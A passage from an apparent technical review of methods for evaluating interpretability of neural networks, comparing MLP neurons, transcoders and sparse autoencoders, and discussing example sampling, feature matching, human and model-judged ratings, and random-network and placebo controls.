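Without any correction, the thresholded neurons did badly on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. On Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction was worse than predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map from the thresholded output to the original one to reduce both measures. With this map, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders.

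This comparison isn't quite equal. The linear map has about 6.6 million weights for a vector of 2,560 numbers, and it was trained directly on the KL divergence. The published transcoders had no such correction and might have caught up if given the same one. The neurons also overtook the transcoders in reconstruction when Shabalin and Piotrowski added a second linear map that passes the layer's input straight to its output, according to the paper's appendix.

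The classification tasks test whether a single feature can tell, for example, positive from negative text. Neurons had the higher average in all nine pairings of a model with a dictionary. The size of the lead is uncertain because, for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the paper's tables gives 0.011 and another 0.040. For each task, the researchers reported the layer with the best result on the test data, which inflates the scores of both methods. The main text describes the neurons in this test as thresholded, but one table labels them dense. If they were dense, the L0 wasn't matched, and the neurons had the advantage of carrying information on every token.

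The phrase test used 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, the researchers picked the single feature that best detected it, then checked whether that feature's strongest example contained the phrase. No single neuron passed this check, but groups of eight neurons detected the phrases well, with an average AUC of 0.98 or more in each of the first six layers.

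Size probably explains part of this result. The transcoder had about 13 times as many features as the model had signed neurons, so it had more room for rare phrases. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 90,000 neurons per layer in the parts it activates selectively, and those neurons reached 20.1 per cent. The transcoder's training method also matters. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder reached 21.7 per cent and a plain TopK transcoder only 2.6 per cent, although the two detected the phrases about equally well.

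### Counting entries or activations

Many of the transcoder features were neurons in a slightly different form. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The table shows how common neuron features are at a layer two thirds of the way through each of four models, with a threshold of 0.6.

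| Model | Share of dictionary entries | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two columns correspond to the feature rate and the activation share from the discussion of sampling. For the 27B model, neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but produce more than four fifths of its activations, because each is active about eight times as often as the dictionary's other entries are on average. The first column counts dead features. Only 74 per cent of the 27B dictionary was live, so if all the neuron features were live, they made up half of the live features.

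The figures also depend on the threshold and the choice of layers. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers, they fall to 17.7 per cent of entries and 55 per cent of activations for the 27B model, but the share of activations is still much larger than the share of entries.

This affects any comparison between neurons and transcoders. If a researcher draws transcoder features uniformly from the 4B model's dictionary, fewer than one in ten will be close relatives of neurons, so the researcher will mostly compare neurons with features that have no neuron counterpart. If the researcher draws features in proportion to their frequency, nearly two in three will be close relatives of neurons, and the two methods will probably look more alike.

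A neuron feature doesn't exactly match its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, even after thresholding. The feature could be clearer than the neuron if it stays inactive in the less relevant contexts.

### Transcoders and SAEs

Before this work on neurons, Shabalin co-wrote *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), which compared transcoders with SAEs on several small language models and favoured transcoders. The paper also introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear map directly from the layer's input to its output.

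Each comparison used the same model, the same 8 billion tokens of training data, the same number of features and the same k. The researchers trained the SAEs on the output of the MLP block and trained the transcoders to predict that same output. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from 40 activating examples, chosen by quantile sampling, and scored it by classifying 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. The researchers scored about 500 features per dictionary, but their description of the method doesn't explain how they chose them. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M with 32,768 features.

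| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, k = 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection, k = 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's loss, k = 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Fuzzing, k = 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Detection, k = 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Increase in the model's loss, k = 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

At equal k, the plain transcoder had clearer features than the SAE but degraded the model's predictions slightly more, so its advantage in interpretability might have come partly from worse reconstruction. This can't explain the skip transcoder's advantage, because it had clearer features than the SAE and also degraded predictions less. The skip transcoder with k = 32 and the SAE with k = 64 degraded predictions by about the same amount (0.73 and 0.79 per cent), and the skip transcoder still scored nearly 15 points higher on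 fuzzing. On three other models, skip transcoders scored 4 to 11 points higher than SAEs on fuzzing.

Sampling error can't explain gaps of this size. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of 500 features per method has a margin of error of about 2 points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The plain transcoder damaged the model more when k doubled, although more active features should reduce the damage. This suggests that at least one of those runs went badly.

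The skip connection also contributes to the output but isn't counted in k. Two dictionaries with 32 active features per token count as equally sparse, even though one also has a full linear map that nobody has to interpret. A fairer test would give the SAE a similar map or score the map as part of the explanation.

These results can be reconciled with the small blinded study by Dunefsky and colleagues, which couldn't rule out a sizeable lead for transcoders. That study also used SAEs trained on the input of the MLP block, while Paulo and colleagues used SAEs trained on the output, and this difference may explain part of the gap they found.

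In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a closely matched comparison of transcoders and SAEs on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model that processes image and text in separate streams. For each stream at three depths, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs at increasing levels of sparsity, with the same architecture and training set-up. Only the objective differed, and both methods had to produce the output of the MLP block, so their errors are directly comparable.

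In all six configurations, the transcoders' error at matched L0 was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower. This is a good result for transcoders because their task is harder. But each curve has only three points, and the comparison measures sparsity and error but not how clear the features are. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, lower error at a matched L0 isn't a reliable sign of better features.

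### Matching feature by feature

Instead of matching whole dictionaries, researchers can look for the same feature in both and compare the two versions. This would allow paired comparisons, which need far fewer features. The usual measure of similarity between two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

and the usual threshold is 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. It is still a loose match, with an angle of up to 46 degrees between the two directions.

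Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this measure to compare SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing that maximized average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

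Two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

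These figures provide a baseline for comparing methods. Suppose 35 per cent of method A's features have a match in method B's dictionary, and retraining A with a new seed gives an overlap of only 42 per cent. Most of the mismatch would then have occurred without any change of method, so the 35 per cent figure doesn't show that the methods find very different things.

The features that match are also an unrepresentative sample. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs had higher autointerpretability scores on average, although many unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. They chose this example for its high score, so it shows only that clear features can be missing from another run.

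Comparing only matched features can miss an important difference between two methods. Suppose dictionaries A and B have 1,000 features each and share 300, of which 90 per cent are clear in both. Of the other 700 in each, 40 per cent are clear in A and 70 per cent in B. The two tie on the matched features, but 55 per cent of all features in A are clear, compared with 76 per cent in B.

Overlap figures vary a lot with the set-up. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time on average. They compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same feature in the other run. One-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches, so the smaller dictionary, the different model and the lack of an encoder comparison are more likely reasons for the higher figure.

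Shabalin and Piotrowski found much lower overlap for their TopK transcoders, which had about 262,000 features. Only about 20,000 features, or 8 per cent, reappeared with a second seed, and over 60 per cent of those were neuron features. They conclude that most of the features transcoders learn reliably are neuron features. Their JumpReLU transcoders don't fit this conclusion well, because about 67,000 features reappeared and there were only 13,000 neuron features. The TopK transcoders were also trained on only about half a billion tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with training, so some of the features that failed to reappear may have needed more of it.

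A feature without a match isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappear lie in much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides this region differently. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set can represent every point in the space, but the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would give an overlap of zero.

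## Strongest examples compared with examples from the whole range

A judge sees only a few examples of each feature, so the choice of examples can affect the judgment even when two sets of features match in every other respect. In several experiments that change only the examples, a feature that looks clear in one set often looks muddled in another.

### The same neuron on different texts

In an early demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on those that began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, it was most active when somebody took out a document,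 a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear interpretation of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the strongest examples or a random draw.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
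| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the strongest examples for random directions in BERT's activation space showed patterns as often as those for neurons, so a clear theme in the strongest examples is poor evidence that a method has found a meaningful unit. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in the same direction form a different group in another dataset.

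They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. This average is rough. They report 25 neurons, but their counts by dataset add up to 25 sets of sentences, so there were probably fewer neurons.

Some patterns in the novels also appeared in a set of Wikipedia passages. The researchers took pairs of a neuron and a word and checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27 per cent of pairs showed such a trend, and about a fifth of those showed the same trend in the Wikipedia passages.

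Quantile sampling covers the whole range of activation, but only within one body of text, so it doesn't solve this problem. A fair comparison also needs to use several kinds of text, and the same ones for both methods. For SAEs, Paulo and colleagues found that average scores hardly depended on whether the examples came from the SAE's own training data. That is mildly reassuring, but a feature could score highly on two datasets with a different description for each.

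### The sort test

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who matched neurons with transcoder features in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also compared the two under both top and quantile sampling. They used a sort test, which works as follows:

1. Pick two features, A and B, from the same method.
2. Show a judge ten excerpts that activate A and ten that activate B. Each excerpt has up to 40 tokens around the point of peak activation.
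3. Show one more excerpt, held out from the display, that activates A or B.
4. Ask the judge which of the two features it belongs to.

With top sampling, which uses only the strongest examples, neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features. With quantile sampling, which draws examples from the whole range, the neurons did clearly worse. The judge was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. Each configuration had 500 trials, so the difference between two accuracies near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 points. The neurons and transcoder features could therefore still differ slightly under top sampling.

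The invented baking feature from the first section scores much better under one rule than the other. If the display and the held-out excerpt both come from its strongest examples, they are all about baking, and the judge will nearly always be right. With quantile sampling, the held-out excerpt is about baking only one time in five. If the judge has to guess the rest of the time, its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent.

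A high score doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning. Suppose half of a neuron's ten strongest examples are about baking and half are about football. A held-out excerpt on either topic resembles five of the displayed examples, so the judge can easily match it to the neuron unless the other feature covers the same topics. The tie under top sampling therefore shows that neurons' strongest examples are recognisable, but not that each neuron stands for one thing.

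The neurons' drop under quantile sampling may come partly from their being active more often than transcoder features. If 64 of the layer's 20,480 signed neurons are active on each token, the average neuron is active on one token in 320. One published transcoder for this layer has about 175,000 live features and an L0 of 47, so its average live feature is active on one token in 3,700. The whole range therefore covers more than ten times as many tokens for the average neuron as for the average live feature. It would be useful to repeat the test with each neuron's threshold raised until it is active as rarely as a typical transcoder feature.

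Paulo and colleagues found something similar for SAEs, using test passages from the whole range of activation. Counting only the most active neurons on each token made neurons more interpretable, but they still scored well below SAE features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski think a neuron's activations fall into several coherent clusters. One neuron they studied was active on "red", "transparent", "visibility" and "appear". They divided the activations of each of 50 randomly chosen neurons into 16 clusters and asked a judge which of two clusters a held-out excerpt came from. The judge was right 93 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that neurons mix several meanings, but a judge might do just as well on a feature purely about baking if its activations split into clusters for bread, cakes and biscuits.

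### Whether strong activations matter most

Neurons either tie with transcoders or lose to them, depending on which activations the comparison uses. Sampling only the strongest activations would be the better way to compare them if those activations accounted for most of the effect on the model's output.

There is a good argument that strong activations matter more than weak ones. A feature's contribution to the layer's output is its activation multiplied by a fixed direction, so an activation of 6 contributes four times as much as one of 1.5. The difference in their effects on the predictions may be even larger, since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. The baking feature's activation averaged 6 on the 2,000 passages about baking and 1.5 on the other 8,000, so baking made up half of the total activation. If we square the averages, baking's share rises to 72,000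 ÷ 90,000, or 80 per cent.

The good KL divergence of the thresholded neurons in the previous section also supports this argument, but it doesn't justify looking at only ten examples. With 64 active neurons per token, the average neuron is active about 31,000 times in the researchers' 10 million tokens, and top sampling shows only ten of those. The thresholded neurons also did badly until the researchers added a trained linear correction, so the discarded weak activations must have contributed something. Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves suspect, from informal checks, that weak activations can be as interpretable as strong ones.

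To find out how much of a feature's effect comes from its strongest activations, researchers could divide its activations into ten groups by strength, set one group at a time to zero, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If removing the strongest tenth caused most of the total change, a description of the strongest examples would cover most of what the feature does. Researchers would also have to remove the weak activations of many features at once, because many small contributions in the same direction can add up to a large one. The test should cover both methods, since weak activations might matter for neurons but hardly at all for transcoder features.

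### Descriptions from strong or mixed examples

The choice of examples also affects the written descriptions that most automated scores depend on. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 SAE features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of the same features from the strongest examples, random activating examples, or examples spread over all ten deciles of activation. A judge then applied each description to 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

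Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and had higher specificity, meaning the judge correctly rejected more non-activating passages. But they had lower sensitivity, meaning the judge recognised fewer activating passages. For every kind of description, sensitivity fell as activations got weaker, and it fell fastest for those based on the strongest examples. These descriptions also had lower average scores on both fuzzing and detection. Random and decile sampling gave very similar scores, although descriptions based on all deciles were sometimes too broad to be informative.

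Testing the descriptions only on strong examples would have hidden this trade-off. But the study's mix of test passages also affects which description wins, as some invented figures show.

| | Written from strongest examples | Written from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages | 77.5% | 82.5% |
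| Accuracy if one passage in 10,000 is activating | 95% | 85% |

The broader description scores higher on the balanced test, but in ordinary text, where almost no passage activates the feature, it would raise three times as many false alarms as the narrower one. Both mixes are valid, but reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is more informative. A comparison of two dictionaries should use the same kind of examples to write the descriptions for both, just as it should show the judge the same kind of examples for both.

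### Text that a feature misses

Top and quantile sampling both show only passages on which the feature is active. Even if every passage shown mentions watermelon, we can't tell whether the feature is active on all mentions of watermelon or on a third of them.

Tian and colleagues measured this directly. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples: the ten strongest, and five more drawn with a preference for strong activations. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten similar texts without seeing a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. A low figure means that the feature is inactive on many of the new texts, even though they resemble its activating examples. In the sensitivity measure used by Paulo and colleagues, a low figure instead means that the description leaves out some of the passages that activate the feature.

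Among the 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since each feature had only ten texts. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.8, chance alone would put about 44 of them at 0.5 or below. But it would put practically none at 0.2 or below, so at least the most extreme cases reflect more than chance. Across all the features analysed, the correlation between sensitivity and autointerpretability was only 0.24.

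A low figure could also mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. Tian and colleagues checked this by having annotators rate 102 texts, all for features with high autointerpretability scores. Each annotator saw a feature's activating examples and one further text, without knowing that text's source. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, the annotators rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable from the examples and only one text as unrelated. They rated 83 per cent of 24 genuine activating texts as indistinguishable. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the features.

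The result still depends on the examples the language model imitated, which were mostly strong. For the baking feature, the model would have written about baking. A high sensitivity would then show that the feature reliably detects baking, but it would show nothing about the 8,000 weaker activations on other topics.

### Ratings beyond the strongest examples

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to test a neuron's description is to show people the examples that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits each one. The score is the share that fit. An alternative is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these.

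Suppose the baking feature is active on 10,000 of a million passages, including 2,000 about baking, and inactive on the other 1,000 passages about baking. The description "baking" fits all the strongest examples, so it scores 100 per cent on the common test. Its IoU is 2,000 ÷ 11,000, or 18 per cent.

Measuring this with human raters is expensive because almost all inputs are irrelevant. A uniform sample of 1,000 passages would contain about ten that activate the feature and three about baking. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, using a model to select the most informative inputs for raters. Weights then correct for the uneven selection, as they do when features are drawn in proportion to their frequency.

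A simple version for the baking feature could use a language model to guess which inactive passages are about baking, and divide 1,000 ratings as follows:

| Group | Passages | Ratings | Passages represented by each rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Feature inactive, model guesses "baking" | 5,000 | 400 | 12.5 |
| All others | 985,000 | 100 | 9,850 |

If the second group contains all 1,000 baking passages that the feature misses, raters should find about 100 baking passages in the first group and 80 in the second. After weighting, these become 2,000 and 1,000, the correct totals. But a single mistaken "yes" in the third group would add 9,850 nonexistent baking passages to the estimate, and the estimated IoU would drop from 18 to 10 per cent.

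Errors by raters are therefore a serious problem, and asking several people about each input only partly solves it. Oikarinen and colleagues combine the ratings with a Bayesian method, which starts with the probability that the description fits an input and updates it with each rating, allowing for the raters' error rate. Suppose one passage in 1,000 in the third group is about baking, and raters are right 95 per cent of the time. After one "yes", the probability that the passage is really about baking is only 2 per cent. After two independent "yes" ratings, it is 27 per cent. A single mistaken "yes" then adds fewer than 200 passages to the estimate instead of 9,850. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, so a poor guess at it can bias the estimate.

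In experiments on vision networks, importance sampling reduced the number of inputs needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method reduced the number of ratings per input by a factor of about 3. Together they reduced the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40, so a study that would have needed 40,000 ratings needs about 1,000. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported factors of about 30 and 5. The saving evidently depends on the set-up, but even the lower figures make it practical to rate examples other than the strongest.

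### Attribution maps from best to worst

Papers on attribution maps have the same problem when they print a few good images. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) instead uses a display called AggAtt, which covers every map in a test set.

They first arrange photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and ask each method to explain the model's score for the class in the top-left corner. Each map gets a localisation score:

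L = positive attribution inside the correct photograph ÷ positive attribution over the whole grid

A map with all its positive attribution in the correct photograph scores 1, and a map that spreads it evenly scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues sort each method's maps from best to worst and divide them at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles. They average the maps in each of the six groups and show the averages in a row. The groups at the ends are small because the methods gave consistent results on most images but very different results on the best and worst few.

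They print individual examples from the best and worst groups next to the averages, always choosing the median map in each group. Under this rule, the researchers can't choose which images to show once the groups are fixed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same display on three-by-three grids, prints the median map from every group, and finds similar trends.

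The display shows failures that are easy to miss in a few selected images. In one experiment, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that the other three photographs could not affect the score. Any attribution to them therefore had to be wrong. RISE, which covers random parts of the image, located the right photograph well for around half of the images and gave noisy maps for the other half. In the ordinary grid, a bad localization score is harder to interpret. If two of the photographs show dogs, the model may be using both, and a map that highlights both would be faithful.

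Averaging the maps works only because the correct photograph is always in the same corner. In ordinary photographs the object can be anywhere, so the average would be a blur, although researchers could still print the median map from each group. Each method's maps are also sorted separately, so the best group for one method may contain different images from the best group for the other. To show which method does better on the same image, researchers would have to sort the images by one method's scores, or by the difference between the two methods' scores, and print both maps for each image they select.

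## Random and untrained controls

A fairly simple way to find out what a score measures is to make some part of the system random, repeat the analysis, and compare the two results. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, could tell that clear patterns were not unique to BERT's neurons only because they also tested random directions.

### What a tie with a random network means

Suppose a dictionary for a trained language model has an average autointerpretability score of 0.85, and a dictionary trained in the same way on a network with random weights has 0.84. The random network has learned nothing, so a dictionary can score this high without reflecting anything a network has learned. The trained model's features may still reflect what it learned, but a score of 0.85 isn't evidence that they do.

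A clearly higher score on the trained network than on the random one is also limited evidence. It shows that the score depends on something the researcher randomised, but the claim may be about something else.

Random controls became well known in interpretability through *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested attribution maps, also called saliency maps. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the tests showed that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights have been randomised. If a map outlines a dog in a photograph, and the same outline appears when the weights are random, the outline must come from the photograph and the method, because random weights contain nothing learned about dogs. A map that does change has passed only a minimal test, since it could depend on the weights and still highlight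 the wrong parts of the image.

### Placebo explanations

Researchers can also randomise the explanation and leave the network unchanged. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some participants random numbers in place of an explanation, much like a placebo in a drug trial.

The 796 participants, recruited online, each completed ten trials. In each trial they saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb listing prices, and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The final test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

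Every explanation was a bar chart of the importance of each input feature. The importances came from one of four sources: the attribution method SHAP, the weights of a ridge linear model, the weights of a lasso linear model, or a random number generator. Each participant saw only one kind. Half of the conditions used 19 numeric features, and the other half added eight more, mostly categorical.

| Explanation | Correct, 19 input features | Correct, 27 input features | Correct overall |
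|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

If participants were split evenly, each kind of explanation received about 2,000 answers, giving a margin of error of roughly 2 points. Lasso would look slightly but significantly useful compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but random numbers did just as well.

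The charts also displayed each model's error on the listing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants who had no better information picked the model with the lower error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten trials with 19 input features and six of the ten with 27, which is very close to the placebo group's score. The researchers treat this as speculation that needs its own experiment, but it shows why random guessing can be the wrong baseline. The placebo group had the same display and cues as everyone else, so only a lead over that group can be credited to the explanation.

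With 27 input features, SHAP led by 69.5 per cent to 60.2. With the same features, people who saw ridge explanations scored 13.5 points lower than people who saw random numbers.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised-network test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained separate SAEs on several versions of each Pythia language model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

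| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised | All weights, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Noise control | The input to the trained model: each token's vector is replaced by fresh noise every time the token appears |

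Most of the SAEs were TopK dictionaries with 32 active features per token, trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues drew 100 random features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described the features and then acted as the judge, mainly in fuzzing tests scored by AUC.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers tested, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The randomised versions scored further below the trained ones in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. If larger networks learn richer features, one would hope to see the gap widen.

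With 100 features per SAE and a standard deviation of, say, 0.15 in scores between features, the margin of error for a single comparison is about 0.04, so a comparison at one layer could miss a modest advantage for training. An overlap at many layers and under three kinds of randomisation is stronger evidence. Heap and colleagues also repeated some of the work with a billion training tokens and got qualitatively similar results.

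The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, a tiny SAE with four active features per token had clearly worse reconstruction than the standard SAEs, but similar autointerpretability scores.

It may seem odd that a random network has anything to interpret. But a random network still receives real text, and its layers preserve much of the structure in that text. Suppose the input x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

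Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse list z the same, so an SAE may be able to recover z from the output. Heap and colleagues found signs in small artificial networks that random layers can even make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in a random language model. The noise control removes the input's structure by giving the same word a different vector each time it appears.

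On this view, an SAE trained on a random network may describe that network quite accurately. The network does respond differently to different words, though not because of anything it learned.

### Features for a single token

An obvious reply to Heap and colleagues is that random networks yield mostly single-token features, which are the easiest to describe. A judge who reads the description "the word *papers*" can find the active tokens without understanding anything else about the text. The scores would then tie because the test is too easy for both networks, and the trained network's dictionary may still contain far more interesting features.

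In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them. In this small model, autointerpretability scores distinguished the trained model from the random one.

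The examples that Heap and colleagues print also support the reply. They show nine randomly sampled features from the three kinds of randomised network, with the three strongest examples of each feature. For all nine, the strongest examples share one token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One of the three features from the trained network follows the same pattern, with "Security" as the shared token, but another is active on phrases about economic development.

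Heap and colleagues had expected such a difference, and they measured it by the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. Let p_t be the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of zero. A feature whose activation is spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits, and one spread evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

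This measure does separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, entropy rises from early to later layers, as expected if later layers represent properties less tied to particular words. In the randomised models, it is generally lower and doesn't rise like this. Entropy is highest for the noise control, whose features activate on many different tokens without any pattern, so high entropy alone doesn't show that features are good.

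Entropy is more informative together with the autointerpretability score. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that responded to more tokens, and so had higher entropy, tended to have lower scores. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, and these features show what training adds. A comparison that reported only the average score would miss them.

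Entropy can make a feature look simpler than it is. A feature that is active only on "the", and only in mathematical prose, has an entropy of zero, even though it depends on context and a random network would be unlikely to have it. Heap and colleagues also calculated entropy from the strongest examples, so a feature that responds most strongly to one token and more weakly to many others would have low entropy too.

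When comparing two methods, it would be sensible to report single-token features separately, because leaving them out can change the gap between the methods considerably, as it did in the blinded ratings by Dunefsky and colleagues.

### A dictionary with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined random controls with a synthetic test with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and generated artificial activations by summing about 20 at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

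When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9 per cent) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7 per cent).

BatchTopK recovered only 9 per cent of the features, but these could account for a much larger share of activations because almost all of them were among the most common. If they were exactly the 297 most common features, they would account for about 60 per cent of all activations. In the version with equally common features, recovering three out of 3,200 is a failure by either measure.

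But that failure may not carry over to real models. The study matched the ratio of features to dimensions found in real dictionaries, but it used so few dimensions that the problem became much harder. Suppose an SAE already had all the correct directions and looked for active features by projecting the activation vector onto each one. With 20 features active at a strength of 1, interference between directions would give about 40 inactive features a reading above 1, compared with about ten active ones. With 160 of 73,728 random directions active in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes in the study's tests on a real model, the same calculation puts only about five inactive features above 1, compared with 80 active ones.

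Crowding can't be the whole explanation either. A later version of the paper adds more SAE designs, of which TopK recovered the true features best. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues regard this advantage as an artefact of synthetic data, because on a real model TopK's lead over random controls was no clearer than the other designs'. The test is still good evidence for the narrower claim that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding most of the features.

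### Dictionaries with random parts

For their tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random: either the encoder, which determines when features are active, or the decoder, which holds their directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, while the encoder learns.
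- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and stay fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each restricted version, it shows results from the kind of random starting vectors that worked best.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
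| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 57% | 48% |
| Classification accuracy with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
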